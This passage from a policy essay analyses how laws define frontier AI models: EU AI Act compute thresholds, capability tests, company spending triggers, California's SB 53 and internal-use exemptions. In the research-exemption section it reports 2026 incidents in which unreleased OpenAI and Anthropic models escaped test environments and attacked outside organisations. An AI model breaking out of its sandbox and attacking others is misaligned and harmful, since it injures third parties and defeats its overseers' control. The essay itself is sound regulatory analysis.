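American tax law accepts more of that uncertainty. When a transaction's economic substance is in question, it counts for income tax only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's position apart from the tax and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than saving tax. A similar rule for chips would have led to a long argument over the H20. Nvidia built it on the H100's large die, which kept its performance density low but also saved the cost of designing a new die.

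An anti-avoidance clause does nothing about omission. A developer who distils a small model because it is cheap to run isn't avoiding anything.

### Letting an agency move the line

A legislature can set a rule's aim and leave the figures to an agency, which can change them faster. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations as technology develops. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months.

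The Commission first has to decide whether the 10²⁵ threshold represents a fixed level of ability or the most advanced models of the day. If it represents a fixed level of ability, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, a threshold that was right at the start of a year would be nearly three times too high by the end, so even annual revisions would leave it well out of date. If the threshold represents the most advanced models, it should probably rise, because leading developers keep using more compute. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so the Commission could fulfil its duty by raising the threshold and releasing older models from the rules.

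Article 52 also lets the Commission designate individual models below the threshold, using criteria that it can amend. The criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* include the number of weights, the size or quality of the dataset, training compute, test results, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered businesses there have access to it, so a distilled model trained with 10²⁴ operations could qualify through its popularity. The scientific panel can prompt a designation by a simple majority vote, according to EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

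Revision and designation can address all three kinds of escape, but only after someone has noticed the problem. BIS took about a year to close the gap that Nvidia had used within weeks. Designation also does not cover similar products. The day after the US government restricted two named Anthropic models in June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under an open licence and advertised it as available across borders, according to Lawfare, an online legal publication.

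American agencies also risk losing in court if they stretch an old definition to cover a new kind of model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses two relevant doctrines. Under *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended this in 2024. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. An agency could lose for either reason, so Congress would have to explicitly grant it the power to revise the definition.

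### Testing what a model can do

Training compute is only a proxy for capability, so a more direct rule would cover any model that reached a certain score on a test. The EU formally has such a rule in Article 51, under which a model poses systemic risk if benchmarks and other tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. Compute only creates a presumption that it does.

Some American writers want to move in the same direction. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, accepts training compute as a workable proxy but wants definitions that focus on capability and are updated over time. The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop such a definition with companies' help.

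A good capability test would identify a dangerous model whatever its name, size or training method, so it would address relabelling, redesign and omission together. Such a test is hard to design. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of its attempts. It will probably fail on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The law would have to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, and a real attacker would not keep to those limits.

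A rule that imposes new legal duties when a developer discovers a dangerous ability in its model may also discourage the developer from looking for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise this objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They add that such abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which ones matter. Regulators would need to settle those questions before applying the rule, although one purpose of regulation is to gather the evidence needed to settle them.

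Regulators can reduce the first problem by running tests themselves. A 2026 European Commission regulation covers how providers must give the Commission access to their models and how independent experts can evaluate them on its behalf. The American government seems to be judging models without a published test. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on "unspecified criteria". This approach is flexible, but a developer can't know in advance whether its model will pass.

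### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would put most of the duties on the few large companies at the frontier, whichever models they build. They compare AI with banking, where regulators supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail. Drugs, by contrast, seldom become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one by one.

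Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models that are fairly safe separately might be dangerous together, if one is a skilled autonomous agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and the other is weak but has that knowledge. Dozens of small models, each far below any compute threshold, might also work together.

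Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when a modified model is new. A company would report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using. It would also report important decisions between these reports. These duties would apply whether the company called a change an update, a new model or a new system around an old one.

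Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer it as an illustration, and suggest that lawmakers could use a different amount or count only spending on compute. They expect a spending threshold to need changing less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

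This trigger still depends on a definition of the product. Covered research means work to train advanced models on broad data with the express or foreseeable aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks. This functional definition is vague, as such definitions usually are, but few companies that spend $1 billion a year on AI would be very unsure whether it applied to them.

For a company above the trigger, this approach deals with relabelling, most redesign and most omissions, because changing one model doesn't remove the company's duties. Its main weakness is that it doesn't cover companies below the trigger. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to $5.6 million, or less than 0.6% of the trigger. That figure excludes salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, so DeepSeek's total spending was much higher. Even so, a small company that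 builds on published weights and methods could produce a strong model for far less than $1 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this objection but reply that the leading companies will still create risks that smaller ones don't, so regulating them remains necessary even if it isn't enough. If dangerous abilities spread widely, governments might have to restrict the use and possession of models, which would threaten personal liberty, or invest heavily in protecting infrastructure. They admit that they have no very good answer for how to regulate models behind the frontier.

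#### Drawing a boundary around the firm

A company could also divide its spending among subsidiaries. Four subsidiaries spending $300 million each would all be below the trigger, despite spending $1.2 billion together. Other areas of law already deal with this problem. American banking law, for example, can treat a company as controlling another if it owns 25% of the voting shares or has a controlling influence over management. Labour law considers whether nominally separate employers share managers, owners and operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these methods would work especially well in AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be obvious.

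They are probably right about subsidiaries, but less so about independent partners. Suppose a laboratory spends $700 million a year on research, and a separate company spends $400 million producing training data for it. Neither controls the other, so a test of common control wouldn't combine their spending. Drawing a boundary around the firm then raises the same difficulty as drawing one between linked data centres.

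Companies can also manipulate spending figures. A company that spends $1.4 billion on chips could say that they are used half the time to serve customers and count only $700 million as research. An auditor could check the total more easily than how the company divided it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if the rules count only the final training run, developers could leave out much of their development work, including anything repeated or discarded.

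#### Versions already in law

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches by basing its heaviest duties on both a developer's revenue and its models' training compute. The $500 million revenue test counts the previous year's revenue of the developer and its affiliates together. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold simply by splitting its business among companies with the same controlling owner.

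Revenue is easier to check than research spending, but it is a worse guide to what a laboratory can build. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. Such a company could spend enough to meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's research-spending trigger and still have no revenue to count under California's test.

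Ball and Ramakrishnan see a model-based trigger with company-wide duties as a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 partly fits this, since it requires developers to publish how they manage risks and protect unreleased weights. But developers largely choose their own safety practices. ARI objects that no American law requires those practices to be adequate and says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

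A proposal in Lawfare would go further by creating a self-regulatory organisation for AI, a body run partly by the industry under a government supervisor. Every frontier developer would have to follow its rules and could appeal against its decisions to the supervisor and then to a federal court. The organisation could update its rules without new legislation, but Congress or the supervisor would still have to decide which companies counted as frontier developers.

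### Models that never leave the company

A rule about products on the market also misses models that a developer uses but doesn't sell. Developers use their own models to write code and help train new ones, sometimes long before release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did.

This makes no difference under Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger. SB 53 also covers internal use by large developers. They must assess and manage catastrophic risks from that use and send summaries of their assessments to the state, normally every three months.

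The EU AI Act is less clear because it is mainly a product law. It covers an AI system once the provider puts it into service, even for its own use, but it covers a general-purpose model only once the provider places it on the market. The explanatory text partly closes this gap by counting a model as on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this the most persuasive argument for covering internal models, because a model usually needs tools and permissions, and therefore a system around it, to do useful work.

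The same text excludes a model used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a coding agent that helps train next year's commercial model is "essential" to a product.

#### The research exemption

Even if internal use is generally covered, the Act exempts two kinds of research. One exemption is for systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, because the Act treats product-oriented research separately. He compares it with EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By that comparison, training a small model to study deception would be exempt, but using a model to improve a company's use of its chips would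 not. Pistillo admits that scale is an uncertain guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but purely scientific.

The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, lists possible ways to exploit the exemption's blurred boundary, such as splitting a model across systems or adding live data to a simulated environment.

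A dispute over this exemption began in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Soares (2026), in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, reported that on 2 August, days after the first incident became public, the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models.

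In September the Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use such as this testing might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wanted the law changed if the exemption covered such incidents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangers from AI, argued that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

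Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that the Commission had found the two companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. The article also reported that lawyers thought the exemption put testing beyond the Act's reach. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

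The companies' best argument is that the exemption's wording covers testing before release. The exception for real-world testing is of limited help to the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a trial intended to gather data, and nobody intended the agents to attack outside organisations. The Commission's guidelines may give it a better argument, because they treat later versions of a model from the same provider as the same model. If the models that escaped were developed from ones already on the market, the duty to assess and reduce their risks may already have applied, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

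### A closed model on sixty chips

The hypothetical closed model wired into about 60 slow chips is a useful case for comparing the five approaches, because neither the American chip rule nor any current export entry for weights would cover it.

Under the EU's functional definition, the set of chips is still a general-purpose model because it performs the same tasks as the file. Selling a physical copy counts as placing the model on the market. The definition works less well if different companies sell the chips, because no chip can perform any task alone and each seller could deny supplying a model.

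An anti-avoidance clause would depend on why a company built its chips. Speed gave Taalas a good commercial reason to wire a model into its HC1. A company that wired in a much larger model but designed the chips to produce only ten tokens per second would give up that advantage, and officials might suspect that it wanted to stay below the chip threshold. The company could answer that slow chips use less power and are easier to cool, and officials would struggle to prove otherwise without internal documents.

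BIS could respond by adding wired-in models to its list, or by sending the company a letter, as it did over the H20. Neither would bring back chips already exported. In Europe, the Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk, but the provider couldn't retrain weights built into circuits. It might have to stop selling the chips or recall them.

A capability test would be simple to apply, since evaluators could question the chips like any other model, but it would be slow. At ten tokens per second, a 10,000-token answer takes nearly 17 minutes, and 1,000 such answers would take almost 12 days on one set of chips. Because the weights can't change, the results should stay valid for longer than usual, unless the chips accept adapters or users find better ways to prompt the model.

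Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, whether the rule applied would depend on who made the chips. A developer that spent over $1 billion a year on research would have the same duties whether it sold its model as chips or as files. But if it licensed the weights to a start-up that made the chips, the start-up would probably be exempt because it spent too little. Taalas, for example, said it had spent only about $30 million on its first product. The rule would then have to cover the developer's decision to license the weights, before anyone built them into a chip.
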